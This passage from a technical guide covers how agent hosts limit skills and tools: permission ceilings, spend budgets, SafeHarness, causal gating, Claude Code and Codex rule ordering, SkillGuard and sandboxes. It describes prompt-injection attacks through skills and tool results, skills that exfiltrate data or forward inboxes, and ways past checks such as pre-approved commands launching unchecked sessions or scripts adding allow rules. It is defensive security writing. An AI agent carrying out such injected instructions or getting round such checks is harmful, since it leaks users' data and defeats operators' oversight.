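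The problem gets worse when an agent loads several skills in one session. The intersection rule narrows each skill's authority, but the agent has the union of their powers. For example, if one skill may read files and another may use the network, the agent can do both, even though neither skill may do both.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often this happens among 1,520 skills from ClawHub. They searched each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or making outbound connections, and defined ten dangerous combinations of them. Individually, 651 skills had none of the ten combinations. These form 211,575 possible pairs, of which 47,075 (22.25%) had at least one dangerous combination when the two skills' capabilities were pooled.

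That figure is an upper bound, because a text search can match a passing mention as well as a real capability. To correct for this, two language models and then a person examined 200 of the matches. After weighting for how common each combination was, Wang and colleagues estimated that 18.2% of the matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). Under a further assumption about how matches overlap, about 4% of all pairs are real risks, all of which a scanner that checks one skill at a time would miss.

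They also tested whether models would use such a combination, by asking them directly to download and run a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted at least the download in all 39 trials and the whole sequence in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control test that changed only the installed skills, models complied most often when no skills were installed. Whether a model used the capabilities its skills made available depended on its own disposition. A platform that only kept a list of bad pairs would leave much of the risk in place, because the agent's built-in tools can already form the same combinations.

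A more direct fix is to make the denials depend on what the session has already done. Once a session has read a protected file, the host can add all outbound connections to *N* until the session ends. This blocks some legitimate work, such as a skill that needs both a credential and the network to log in to a service. In that case, the host can keep the credential from the agent and attach it to the request on the agent's behalf.

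### Permitted payments that exceed a budget

Small actions can also add up. If a skill may spend up to $50 per payment, twenty payments can total $1,000 without breaking the limit. The host needs a total budget as well as a limit on each payment.

A running total works only when payments happen one after another. Suppose the budget is $200 and the agent has spent $120. Two copies of the agent running in parallel each check the balance, find $80 left and pay $50. Both checks were correct at the time, but total spending is now $220. To prevent this, the host has to reserve the money before each payment begins. The first copy's reservation reduces the available balance to $30, so the host refuses the second payment.

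Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, specifies this procedure in detail. The central rule is a subtraction:

remaining = total − consumed − reserved

Before a payment, the host checks the remaining balance and reserves the amount in a single database transaction, so no other payment can come between the two steps. Just before it contacts the payment service, it checks again that nobody has withdrawn the permission and moves the amount from "reserved" to "consumed". If the service never replies, the amount stays consumed, because the payment may have gone through. The host can release a reservation only if it can prove that the payment never started. Each operation has an identifier that the database accepts only once, so resending the same request can't trigger a second payment.

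Every copy of the agent has to use the same database. With two separate databases, each could approve the full $200, for a total of $400. If a platform can't share one database, Schrock requires it to restrict the budget to a single server or describe it as a limit per server. The host must also work out what a proposed action is without relying on the requester's labels. If it can't decide whether the action is within scope, it must refuse, as it should for an unrated action.

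The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Schrock submitted it as an individual, and it has no formal standing in the IETF's standards process. The sixth revision, dated 9 September 2026, has an intended status of "Experimental" and expires on 13 March 2027. Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, has built a prototype with tests for overspending and repeated requests, but the prototype doesn't yet conform to the draft. For example, it checks whether permission has been withdrawn when it reserves the money, but doesn't check again just before payment. There is no independent implementation and no record of production use, so a platform can use the accounting method but can't yet rely on the draft as a standard.

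### A ceiling that falls after an attack

The ceilings described so far stay fixed until a person changes them. SafeHarness, the host that Lin and colleagues built, also lowers the ceiling when it detects an attack.

SafeHarness filters text before it reaches the model, including tool results, and marks suspicious passages as untrusted. When the model proposes a tool call, the host checks whether the agent has the privilege to make it. If so, it checks the call's safety with fixed rules and sends unclear cases to a separate model. For the most ambiguous calls, that model judges whether the user's intent or an injected instruction more likely caused the call. SafeHarness also saves the state of the environment every three steps so it can undo changes after an attack.

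The privilege check uses tokens, which are signed records of permission. At the start of a session, the host issues a token for each tool at or below the current ceiling. By default, a token expires after 600 seconds or 50 calls. A call must have a valid token and be at or below the ceiling, and the tool's description must match the signature the host made when it registered the tool. Checking the signature detects hidden instructions that an attacker has added to the description since then.

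When the host confirms an injection attack, it restores the last saved state and lowers the ceiling by one tier. If the separate model clearly judges an action "unsafe", the host also lowers the ceiling but doesn't restore the saved state. The first reduction removes destructive tools, the second network tools, and the third tools that run programs. After a fourth, the agent can only read. The ceiling rises by one tier after five consecutive safe actions, which keeps a single false alarm from restricting the agent for the rest of the session.

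A platform should use this mechanism alongside fixed ceilings, because SafeHarness starts with all five tiers open. On the scale of 0 to 4, its ceiling is 4 minus the number of reductions. If the organization ceiling is 3 and the session ceiling is 2, the first two detected attacks would change nothing, since min(3, 2, 4 − 2) is still 2. The third would lower the ceiling to 1. For the first detection to lower the ceiling, the host would have to subtract from the effective ceiling of 2 instead of from 4.

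An attacker who knows about automatic recovery could have a hostile skill make five harmless reads to regain a tier. The fixed ceilings limit this too, because recovery can never take the skill above 2. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the system remain an open problem. The order of the tiers also has the flaw described earlier. After two reductions the network tools are gone, but a program the agent runs could still open a connection unless the rule-based check or a sandbox stops it.

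To test the whole system, Lin and colleagues used the first 200 tasks of Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 tasks involving safety risks. They ran each task without an attack and under five kinds of attack: instructions planted in the task, instructions planted in tool results, altered tool descriptions, fabricated conversation history, and all four combined. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, with and without its reasoning mode, and had one of three designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The multi-agent design adds a critic that reviews each action. The self-evolving design stores reusable skills in memory, so it is the closest of the three to a skill platform.

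They compared SafeHarness with an unprotected baseline and three other defenses: a safety policy in the model's instructions, a filter on inputs and outputs, and a version of LlamaFirewall, which combines pattern detection with a model's review of the agent's reasoning. The safety policy was the strongest of the three in every design and mode. The table gives the share of runs, excluding failed ones, in which the agent acted unsafely, and the share of all runs in which it completed the task.

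| Design and mode | Unsafe, no protection | Unsafe, safety policy | Unsafe, SafeHarness | Completed, no protection | Completed, SafeHarness |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| ReAct, standard | 51.2% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 95.3% | 94.3% |
| ReAct, reasoning | 57.3% | 43.1% | 34.6% | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| Multi-agent, standard | 45.0% | 31.9% | 26.3% | 86.5% | 77.9% |
| Multi-agent, reasoning | 48.2% | 39.3% | 33.8% | 91.3% | 83.7% |
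| Self-evolving, standard | 62.0% | 54.2% | 39.2% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| Self-evolving, reasoning | 61.8% | 49.5% | 38.1% | 95.4% | 94.8% |

On average, SafeHarness cut the unsafe rate by about 38% and the attack success rate by about 42% compared with no protection. According to the paper's text, the unsafe rate fell by 22.7 to 23.7 percentage points for all three designs in reasoning mode, but its results show a drop of only 14.5 points for the multi-agent design. A few sentences of safety policy, with nothing to enforce them, achieved between a third and 70% of SafeHarness's improvement.

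The multi-agent design completed noticeably fewer tasks under SafeHarness. Lin and colleagues attribute this to blocked unsafe actions, and their figures support that explanation. In standard mode without an attack, completion fell from 81.5% to 69.5%. But the share of tasks completed safely, calculated from the published rates, rose slightly from 45.0% to 47.5%, so most of the lost completions had been unsafe.

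Agents under SafeHarness still acted unsafely in 26% to 39% of runs. Fabricated history was especially effective against the self-evolving design, where the unsafe rate stayed near 56%. These rates may not carry over to a real platform, because the tools were simulated and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring. The main comparison also switched on all of SafeHarness's defenses together, so it supports the combination but can't show how much the falling ceiling contributed. The case for the ceiling itself still rests on the logic of the minimum rule.

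### Hiding risky tools until someone authorizes them

SafeHarness withdraws tools after it detects trouble. Iyer and Babu's risk-aware causal gating instead hides a risky tool from the agent until the task requires it and a trusted source has authorized it. For example, an agent summarizing an email doesn't need to send or delete anything. If the tools for sending and deleting are unavailable while the agent reads the email, an instruction hidden in the email can't make the agent use them.

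The host keeps a description of each tool that lists the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorization it requires. At each step, the host searches for the best sequence of tools from the current state to the goal. A sequence scores worse if it is long or contains risky tools. Each tool adds a risk penalty of 0 for low risk, 1 for medium or 4 for high, multiplied by a weight the operator chooses. The host then shows the agent only the next tools in the sequence, and leaves out any medium-risk or high-risk tool whose authorization is missing.

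Suppose the user asks the agent to reply to an email about the budget. The agent can see the tools for finding the email and drafting a reply, but the host hides the sending tool until it has recorded that the recipient is confirmed. If that confirmation is missing, the host offers the lowest-risk trusted tool that could obtain it. If no such tool exists, the host stops and requests outside help.

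The method depends on authorization coming from a user's confirmation or a system check, not from text that the agent reads. Otherwise, an attacker could authorize an action by writing "recipient confirmed" in an email.

Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 tasks of their own, 80 of which made a risky tool tempting before the agent had authorization to use it. They ran three differently worded attacks on each of those 80, for a total of 240 trials. In place of a model, they used a simple program that followed any injected instruction whose tool was visible to it. With all 100 tools visible, every attack succeeded. Showing only the next useful tools, without regard to risk, cut the attack success rate to 25%, and adding the authorization rule cut it to zero. The agent still completed every task at the recommended weight. At a quarter of that weight, it failed half of the tasks that needed authorization,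 because the host chose a short, risky route and then blocked it.

On each of the seven commercial and open models, attacks succeeded 25% of the time without the authorization rule and never with it. These identical results are weak evidence about the models, because a quarter of the 80 tasks contained a risky shortcut and the rule made the dangerous tool unavailable. The zero rate confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but it isn't comparable with SafeHarness's rates, which come from a benchmark that other researchers wrote. When Iyer and Babu let the attacks forge the authorization, the success rate went back up to 25%.

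The test's authorization rules are also looser than a real platform should accept. In the test, reading an email or a file can establish that deleting it is approved. Iyer and Babu specify that such approvals come from verified data or a user's action, not from the text itself, but a host that copied the rule without that safeguard would treat access to a file as permission to delete it. The method also doesn't stop an agent from misusing a tool after it is authorized, and because it rates each tool separately, it can miss harm from a sequence of permitted steps.

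Hiding tools and setting a risk ceiling work well together. The ceiling determines which tools the host can ever show, and the authorization rule determines when it shows them, so no authorization can reveal a tool above the ceiling. Both depend on the host refusing calls to tools it hasn't shown, because otherwise the agent may still be able to call a hidden tool by name.

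## Checking each action outside the skill

A host that hides a tool still needs code to refuse calls to it. Ceilings, grants and denials also need code to apply them to each request. This check has to run between the model and the tool, where a skill's text and scripts can't alter it.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the agent running the release-notes skill asks to write its draft to `RELEASE-NOTES.md`, and the file from the last version is still there. A host with the limits described so far would handle the request like this:

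1. The host intercepts the call. At this point the request is only data, and nothing has run.
2. It resolves the real target by turning the file name into a full path and following any links to the file that the write would change.
3. It looks up the action in its own risk table. Writing to a file in the project is level 1. If the table had no entry, the host would stop here.
4. It applies the denials and the ceiling. No rule denies this file, and level 1 is below the effective ceiling of 2.
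5. It checks whether a person must approve. The operator requires consent before the agent overwrites an existing file, so the host shows the developer the full path and the proposed change. If the developer says no, the host refuses the call.
6. It checks the permissions. The organization and the user have both granted writing to this file.
7. It runs exactly the call it checked.
8. It records the decision, as it also does when it refuses.

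The order of steps 4 to 6 matters when more than one rule matches. Denials come first so that no approval or grant can override them. Required approvals come before grants so that a broad grant can't switch off a prompt. An action the developer approves at step 5 still needs a grant at step 6. The host may look up the grant before it shows the prompt, so that the developer isn't asked to approve something the host will refuse.

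Step 2 is easy to get wrong. If `RELEASE-NOTES.md` were a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, it could lead to the host's own settings, and a check on the name alone would approve changing them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies an allow rule only if both the requested path and the file it leads to match the rule, but applies a deny rule if either one matches. Its writing tools reject any path that is itself a link or whose destination Claude Code can't work out. When a tool opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the same place, because another program could have changed the link after the check.

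A useful record contains the call as the model proposed it, the resolved target, the risk level, the rule that decided the outcome and any answer a person gave. In an example from grith's *Capability enforcement*, the proxy denies a command that lists the contents of a folder. It prints the decision, the total score of 11.0 and each filter's share of that score, which is 1.0 for the risk of running a shell command and 10.0 because the caller has no permissions. An operator can then see which rule to change. The log needs the same protection as the rules, since an agent that can edit the log can hide what it did.

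### Where to store the rules

The host reads its rules at steps 3 to 6, so the agent's account must not have write access to the files that contain them. The Copilot flaw of 2025 arose because the agent could write to such a file.

Claude Code stores some of its permission rules where the agent could change them. When a user answers a prompt for a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code usually saves the new rule in a settings file inside the project, and the rule applies to later sessions in that project. Claude Code normally asks before the agent writes to the folder containing that file, but not in the mode that bypasses permissions. Its file rules also don't apply to a script that opens files itself, so a script such as `collect.py` could add allow rules for later sessions unless the operating system stops it.

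An organization can enforce mandatory rules through Anthropic's managed settings, which it deploys to each machine. User settings, project files and command-line options can't override them, except that for a few settings a stricter value from a lower level still applies. How easily someone can tamper with managed settings depends on where the organization stores them.

| Where the policy is | Who can change it on the machine |
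| - | - |
| On a server, with a cached copy on the machine | Anyone who can edit the cache, until the next successful download |
| In a macOS configuration profile or the machine-wide Windows registry | A local administrator |
| In a file in a system folder | A local administrator, or the user under Windows Subsystem for Linux |
| In the user's own part of the Windows registry | The user |

Agents in containers often have administrator rights, which let them change the policy if it is stored in the same container. The operator should therefore run the agent under an ordinary account or keep the policy outside the container.

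An organization can also disable its own policy by deploying a second one. By default, Claude Code uses only the highest-ranked administrator source that contains at least one policy setting and ignores nearly everything in the others. If a company has a strict settings file on every laptop and later sends out one unrelated preference from the server, the server's policy replaces the file. Claude Code shows no warning, although its `/status` command names the source it skipped. Since version 2.1.242, administrators have been able to merge the sources instead. Merging applies the strictest value of each lock, but it also combines the lists of allow rules, so an administrator has to control every merged source.

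### Deny, then ask, then allow

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. A deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule requires the user's confirmation, and an allow rule lets the action run without a prompt. Claude Code checks them in that order and applies the first rule that matches, so a narrower allow rule can't override a broader deny or ask rule. For example, if an organization denies every command that begins with `aws`, the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud, a user's rule allowing `aws s3 ls` has no effect.

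Whoever wrote the denial has to rewrite it to make an exception. For files, Claude Code also accepts entries that exempt certain paths from earlier denials in the same list, but an exemption in a project's settings can't cancel a managed denial. A denial at any level holds at every other level. This matches the set *N* in the formula for effective authority, because parties can add denials but can't remove each other's.

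Managed settings don't stop developers from adding their own allow rules unless the organization turns on `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from every other source. The option also discards developers' own deny and ask rules, so Anthropic advises administrators to copy any they rely on into the managed settings.

Claude Code applies the allow rules in a project's shared settings only after the user has trusted the folder, but it applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately because they can only restrict the agent.

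When a user turns on the sandbox, shell commands inside it run without a prompt by default, even if an ask rule covers the whole shell. Ask rules for particular commands still apply. The mode that bypasses permissions removes all prompts, but managed settings can disable it. Disabling the mode would block the method Evans used, in which a pre-approved shell command started a second session with its checks off.

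### What a skill's pre-approval can change

A skill's `allowed-tools` line works like an allow rule that lasts for one turn, so any matching deny or ask rule overrides it. The table shows how the documented rules apply in Claude Code's Manual mode to the release-notes skill, whose header pre-approves `Bash(git:*)`.

| The organization's rules | `git log` | `git commit` | `git push` |
| - | - | - | - |
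| None for `git` | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Ask before `git push` | Runs | Runs | Asks |
| Deny `git push` | Runs | Runs | Refused |
| Deny `git push` and ignore all rules outside managed settings | Runs | Asks | Refused |

A plain `git log` runs in every row because Claude Code treats it as read-only. Claude Code asks about read-only `git` commands only in certain cases, such as when the same command line changes folders first or when a rule requires it to ask. The skill needs no other `git` command, so its author gained little by pre-approving all of `git`, which mainly affects commands that change something.

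The last row applies only to Claude Code 2.1.282 or later. In those versions, according to Anthropic, the `/status` command lists each skill whose pre-approvals Claude Code has ignored in the session. A skill's header can also include a `disallowed-tools` line, which removes tools until the user's next message, so it can only reduce what the agent can do.

Plugins can also remove prompts with a hook that runs before a tool call. The hook can block the call, force a prompt or approve it. Deny and ask rules still apply after a hook approves a call, but if no rule covers the call, the hook can remove the default prompt. Unlike a skill's pre-approval, a plugin's hook isn't limited to one turn. An organization that wants a person to confirm an action should write an ask rule for it rather than rely on the default.

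Users can also install extensions called mods, some of which answer permission checks. Such a mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks, but only if the machine has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login. Otherwise, the call stays blocked unless the organization allows the override. On a personal machine, then, a skill's header can't override a user's deny rules, but some mods can.

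### How Codex compares

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which users can change, but only until Codex next starts. Only a requirement can set an upper limit on permissions. For example, an administrator can limit Codex to two sandbox modes, read-only and writing inside the workspace. If a user's configuration specifies full access, Codex falls back to a permitted value and notifies the user.

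Codex resolves conflicts between command rules in the same order as Claude Code: forbid, then prompt, then allow. Command rules that administrators write in the requirements can forbid a command or require a prompt, but they can't allow a command, so a mistake in them can't give the agent more authority.

Ordinary rule files are more permissive by default. If a rule omits the decision, it defaults to "allow", the most permissive option, and the command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. In January 2026, OpenAI listed the project's own folder among the places from which Codex loads rules and skills. A repository could therefore contain both a skill and a rule that lets the skill's commands run outside the sandbox. An administrator's requirement forbidding those commands would still override the rule. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a separate switch for skill approvals.

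When several administrator sources set the same requirement, Codex uses the value from the highest-ranked source, even if another source's value is stricter. Lower-ranked sources can fill in only what the higher ones leave unset. A loose value from the cloud would therefore override a strict one in a file on the machine.

Administrators can also block Codex from reading particular files. To enforce this, Codex limits the session to the two restricted sandbox modes. On Windows without a Linux layer, however, the block covers only Codex's own file tools, not shell commands. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warns that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on a computer regardless of configuration. OpenAI may have fixed this since, but platform operators should test the setting by having Codex try to read a blocked file before they rely on it.

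### Why matching command text is not a security boundary

Anthropic explains that a shell rule such as "deny `git push`" matches the command as the model wrote it and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The same program can run in a form the rule doesn't match. Rules meant to restrict a command's arguments, such as the address it contacts, are "fragile" for the same reason. A command's effect depends on how the shell and the program interpret its text, and a rule can't cover every interpretation.

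Claude Code splits a compound command into its parts and requires permission for each one, while a deny rule blocks the whole command if any part matches. It removes a fixed set of wrapper programs before comparing the command with a rule. If it can't fully parse a command, it doesn't treat the command as read-only and asks for approval. It always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. These measures catch more of the ordinary variations in a command than a simple comparison would, but the rules still only match text and don't limit what the program can do once it runs.

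A missed match is much more dangerous for a deny rule than for an allow rule. When an allow rule fails to match, Claude Code usually asks the user, which takes a few seconds, but when a deny rule fails to match, the remaining rules decide. The release-notes header pre-approves everything that begins with `git`, so while it is in force, an unusual form of `git push` could run without a prompt. If the header pre-approved only `git log`, Claude Code would ask first. Short lists of permitted commands are therefore safer than long lists of forbidden ones.

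File rules have a similar limit. A rule against reading a password file covers Claude Code's own file tools and the shell commands it recognizes, such as those that print a file, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. Anthropic recommends the operating system's sandbox for limits that must hold however a command is written, and a custom hook for organizations that want to inspect the full command with their own logic. The surest way to block `git push` is to keep the shared server's credentials away from the agent.

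### Checks that fail open

A check fails open if an error in it lets actions through, and fails closed if the error blocks them. grith documents a case of failing open. Its capability filter assigns each call to one category, such as reading files, running shell commands or making web requests. The operator lists which categories each caller may use. A call outside the list scores 10.0, which is enough to deny it whatever the other filters add.

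The filter ships with an empty list, which blocks nothing. Once the operator adds the first entry, the filter denies every caller that has no entry of its own. If the file later contains a syntax error, grith falls back to the empty list built into the program. It starts normally and loads the filter, but the filter scores every call at zero, and no error appears at the default logging level. An operator who mistypes a bracket while tightening the list would switch off the whole filter without knowing it, though grith's other filters would keep working.

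This happens because the filter treats a broken list as empty, and an empty list as "not in use". A safer filter would either keep the last valid list or refuse to start. Until grith changes this, it makes sense to follow its own advice and check after every edit that the filter denies a call it should deny.

Claude Code and Codex also fail open in some circumstances.

| Host | Error | Result |
| - | - | - |
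| grith | The capability file doesn't parse | Runs without capability limits |
| Claude Code | The managed settings file doesn't parse | Refuses to start |
| Claude Code | The operating system denies access to the managed file, and no other administrator source has a policy | Starts without that policy |
| Codex | The machine has no valid cached policy, and the download fails | Runs without the cloud-managed requirements |

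The second and third rows differ only in what is wrong with the file. An administrator who accidentally makes the policy file readable only by the root account turns the policy off for everyone else. Claude Code records the failure in its status output, but a user has little reason to look there.

Anthropic handles damaged values more carefully. Since version 2.1.282, Claude Code treats certain locks as on if it can't read their values, including the lock that makes it ignore rules outside managed settings. If it can't read a list of deny or ask rules at all, it also ignores the allow rules in the same block, so those permissions don't take effect without the restrictions their author wrote with them.

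For Codex, an organization can reduce the risk by putting the same requirements in a system file on each machine. Under OpenAI's layering rules, the file still applies if the download fails.

### SkillGuard

The Claude Code and Codex rules cover the whole session, with no separate policy for each skill. *SkillGuard* describes an experimental system that gives each skill its own list of permissions and checks the agent's actions against that list. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the Australian National University modeled the system on Android, where each app declares the permissions it needs. SkillGuard connects to an agent through hooks, so the agent's code doesn't have to change.

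Each skill comes with a manifest in JSON, a common data format. An entry names a type of action and states whether SkillGuard should allow it, ask the user or deny it. It can also limit the action to certain files. An entry for the release-notes skill might look like this:

```json
{
  "capability": "file.write",
  "effect": "confirm",
  "constraints": {
    "workspace_only": true,
    "resource_scope": ["RELEASE-NOTES.md"]
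  },
  "fallback_msg": "Replaces the current release notes."
}
```

SkillGuard starts each session policy with a set of default permissions. It adds a skill's manifest when the agent loads the skill, and the user's approvals as they come in. Before each tool call, SkillGuard translates the call into one of its action types and looks for a matching entry in the policy. If the entry calls for confirmation, the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session or deny it. A session-long approval keeps the limits of the original entry, so approving writes to `RELEASE-NOTES.md` doesn't give access to the rest of the folder.

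Shell commands get a second check, because a single command can read files, install software and contact a server. If the policy permits the command, a small read-only agent examines it and any workspace scripts it refers to, then lists the actions they would perform. SkillGuard compares that list with the policy. In one test, a skill for editing documents had an added "backup" step, whose script sent the document to an outside server. The manifest didn't include sending data to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script. If the analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command, which is the right default. But the analysis depends on a language model's reading of the code, so it can miss something that a sandbox would stop.

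The paper is inconsistent about actions that the manifest doesn't mention. SkillGuard asks the user about them in the description of access control, but blocks them in the description of enforcement. A platform that adopts the design should block them, because otherwise a user's click could give a skill authority that its author never requested.

SkillGuard also relies on the manifest more than a platform should. A skill's declarations become part of the session policy, so requesting a permission partly grants it. The defaults and the prompts for dangerous actions limit this, but it is safer to allow only permissions that appear both in the request and in grants stored elsewhere. Because the policy applies to the whole session, a permission declared by one skill may also be available to another skill in the same session.

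### What SkillGuard's tests found

The researchers first tested whether SkillGuard's list of permissions was broad enough for real skills. They collected 1,260 skills from the marketplace SkillsMP, taking the ten most popular and ten random ones from each of 63 categories. Two researchers read each skill and noted every kind of object it explicitly told the agent to act on, such as a file, a web page or a software package. They found 1,408 mentions in 784 skills, and SkillGuard's list covered all but one of these mentions (99.93%). The other 476 skills named no such object and didn't count toward the result.

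This shows that the vocabulary covers nearly everything written in skills, but not how often SkillGuard correctly identifies what a script does when it runs. The two readers also had to settle a fair number of disagreements. Their agreement before discussion was 0.662 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The second test used 50 skills from SkillInject, a public benchmark that pairs safe skills with versions containing a harmful instruction. Some instructions blended in with the skill's normal text, and others were obvious. Three agents ran the skills with and without SkillGuard: Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Codex CLI with GPT-5.4-mini, and Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5. Another model judged whether each attack succeeded and whether the agent completed the legitimate task. The researchers measured task completion only on the skills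 with blended instructions and excluded destructive runs. Each cell gives the rate without SkillGuard, then the rate with it.

| Agent | Blended attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
| - | - | - | - |
| Gemini CLI | 78.0% → 54.0% | 56.0% → 36.0% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex CLI | 24.0% → 6.0% | 48.0% → 14.0% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code | 4.0% → 2.0% | 6.0% → 4.0% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
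| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

The averages combine very different results from different agents. SkillGuard stopped roughly three-quarters of the attacks that had worked on Codex, but more than half of the blended attacks on Gemini still succeeded. On Claude Code, the number of successful attacks differed by only one for each type, which is too few to show an effect. Claude Code's attack success rate was already low without SkillGuard, partly because it refused suspicious instructions or checked with the user, and partly because it often failed to finish complicated tasks, including harmful ones.

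Only Codex completed fewer legitimate tasks with SkillGuard, dropping from 40 of 41 to 32. It lost a fifth of the tasks it had been completing, though the researchers call the decrease slight. They suggest that the manifests left out actions that Codex needed. If so, a production platform would have to correct manifests as it found the gaps, and someone other than the skill's author would have to decide on each addition.

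SkillGuard increased token use by 24.7% on average. Its effect on running time depended on how the agent responded to a refusal. Claude Code tended to stop, and its average running time fell from 338 to 193 seconds. Codex looked for another way to do the task, and its average rose from 190 to 365 seconds. Gemini also retried, and its average rose from 258 to 343 seconds.

Two features of the test limit what it shows about hostile skill authors. First, the researchers wrote the manifests themselves from the safe version of each skill and only then added the attacks, which resembles someone tampering with a skill after an honest review. An author who planned the attack from the start could declare the permissions it needed. Second, the test approved every declared request automatically. The researchers argue that a real user would refuse some of these requests, so the results understate the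 protection. That is true only if SkillGuard blocks undeclared actions outright. If it asked the user to approve those too, the user might allow some attacks that the test counted as blocked.

### Why many attacks still succeed

The attacks that got past SkillGuard were of two main types. In the first, the attack needs only permissions that the skill already has. For example, one altered email skill told the agent to forward every message in the inbox to another address, supposedly for monitoring. Forwarding uses the same permissions as sending an ordinary email, so SkillGuard had no basis for stopping it.

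In the second type, the harm is in the content. An altered document skill contained an instruction to replace politically sensitive words. The agent read and wrote the same file it would have for a legitimate edit.

The researchers propose finer permissions that name the web addresses a skill may contact. These would stop a skill from sending data to an unfamiliar server. They wouldn't stop the email attack if the mail service uses the same address for both kinds of message. To stop that attack, the policy would have to limit the recipients or the number of messages.

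Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) works at this level of detail. *SkillGuard* describes it as a programmable policy layer between an agent and its tools that makes fine-grained, deterministic decisions about each call. The same call under the same policy therefore always gets the same answer. That isn't guaranteed for SkillGuard's analysis of shell commands, because a model does it. A policy could permit the email tool only for recipients in the user's address book, and an operator could test that rule before relying on it. But somebody has to write such rules for each tool, and a policy on tool calls doesn't govern what a skill adds to the model's instructions. It also wouldn't catch the altered document, because a legitimate edit could make the same kind of call.

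## Limiting scripts, network access and credentials

Even a precise policy on tool calls can't limit what a script does once it starts. After the host approves `python3 collect.py`, the operating system handles every file the script opens, process it starts and connection it makes, so limits on those have to apply at the operating system level.

### A script that tries to read a credential file

Suppose an update to `collect.py` adds a line that opens the developer's cloud credentials file in the home folder, outside the project. SKILL.md may forbid this, but Python doesn't enforce those instructions. The host's permission rules still allow the command because the command's text hasn't changed. A host rule against reading the credential file doesn't help either, because the script opens the file itself.

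The operating system then checks which account is running the script. On an ordinary laptop, the script runs as the developer, who owns the file, so the read succeeds. The operating system would have refused if the host had started the script in a sandbox that exposes only the project. If the sandbox's list of readable files is wrong, blocking outgoing connections can still keep the contents on the machine, and keeping the credentials in a separate service leaves no file to read.

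Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, put a secret in a file in the user's home folder, then asked four agents over a messaging service to fetch it and send it back. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, sent the secret, but IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, which all ran with some form of sandbox, did not. The request came from a chat message rather than a skill's script, but a script's attempt to read the file would also depend on whether a process acting for the agent can open it.

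### Where to run the script

The operator first chooses how far to separate the script from the rest of the machine.

| Boundary | What it stops | What it costs | What it leaves open |
| - | - | - | - |
| Separate user account | Reading files that only the developer's account may open | Managing who owns the shared project files | Files open to every account, the network, flaws in the shared kernel (the core of the operating system) |
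| Container | Reaching host files and processes that the operator hasn't passed in | Building and updating container images | Whatever the operator passes in, permitted network access, flaws in the shared kernel |
| Virtual machine | The same, plus most attacks on the host's kernel, because the guest system has its own | More memory and slower starts | Shared folders, permitted network access, flaws in the virtual machine software |

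An operator can undo any of these limits with a single setting chosen for convenience. For example, a container that includes the developer's whole home folder lets the script reach the credential file again.

A sandbox can enclose individual tools or the whole agent. IronClaw runs its tools in WebAssembly, a format for running programs in a restricted environment, but tools it reaches through a Model Context Protocol server aren't restricted this way. NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper around OpenClaw, puts the entire agent in a container and builds the configuration into the container image so that the agent can't rewrite it. This restricts more of what the agent can do, but every skill shares the same container. Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default, so a platform that supports several operating systems may have a sandbox on only some of them.

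A virtual machine also makes it easy to discard changes. Pirch and colleagues restored each machine to a clean saved state before every test, so nothing from one attack could affect the next. A platform that did this after every job would remove anything a script had planted inside the machine, but it would also delete caches and other files that might have saved time.

### Readable and writable paths

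For the release-notes skill, the operator can make the project's history, the saved pull-request descriptions and `collect.py` readable, and only `RELEASE-NOTES.md` writable. Python also needs to read its own libraries, so the readable paths must include some system folders. Finding the right permissions takes trial and error, and tools that store temporary files in unexpected places will fail until someone gives them a folder for those files.

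System folders should be read-only. Pirch and colleagues point out that a skill that can overwrite a helper program, or change where the system looks for programs, can replace a tool the agent trusts. The next call to that tool passes every check but runs different code. NemoClaw makes some paths read-only, but a skill can still redirect trusted tools.

Path limits control who can write a file, not whether its contents are safe for whatever reads it next. The security researcher Elad Meged found this weakness in automated workflows that run an agent in several stages. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that Codex's sandbox protected a fixed list of paths, while later stages trusted files that earlier stages had written in the shared workspace. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding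 Agents*, names AGENTS.md, which contains standing instructions for the agent, as one such file. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as an untrusted input. Other platforms can keep instruction files read-only during a job and give each stage a fresh copy of the project with only the outputs it needs.

Skills in the same sandbox can also read each other's files. Pirch and colleagues had one skill save a secret and another try to retrieve it. The second skill succeeded on all three agents where the test applied. A private temporary folder for each skill would fix this only if the scripts of different skills also ran under different limits.

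### Limits that child processes inherit

`collect.py` starts `git`, which may start other programs. A limit on the Python process alone would still let those programs open the credential file. On Linux, the host can avoid this with seccomp, which restricts the requests a process can make to the kernel, and Landlock, which restricts the files it can reach. Any process that the restricted process later starts inherits both restrictions and can't remove them. The host therefore has to apply the restrictions before it starts the script.

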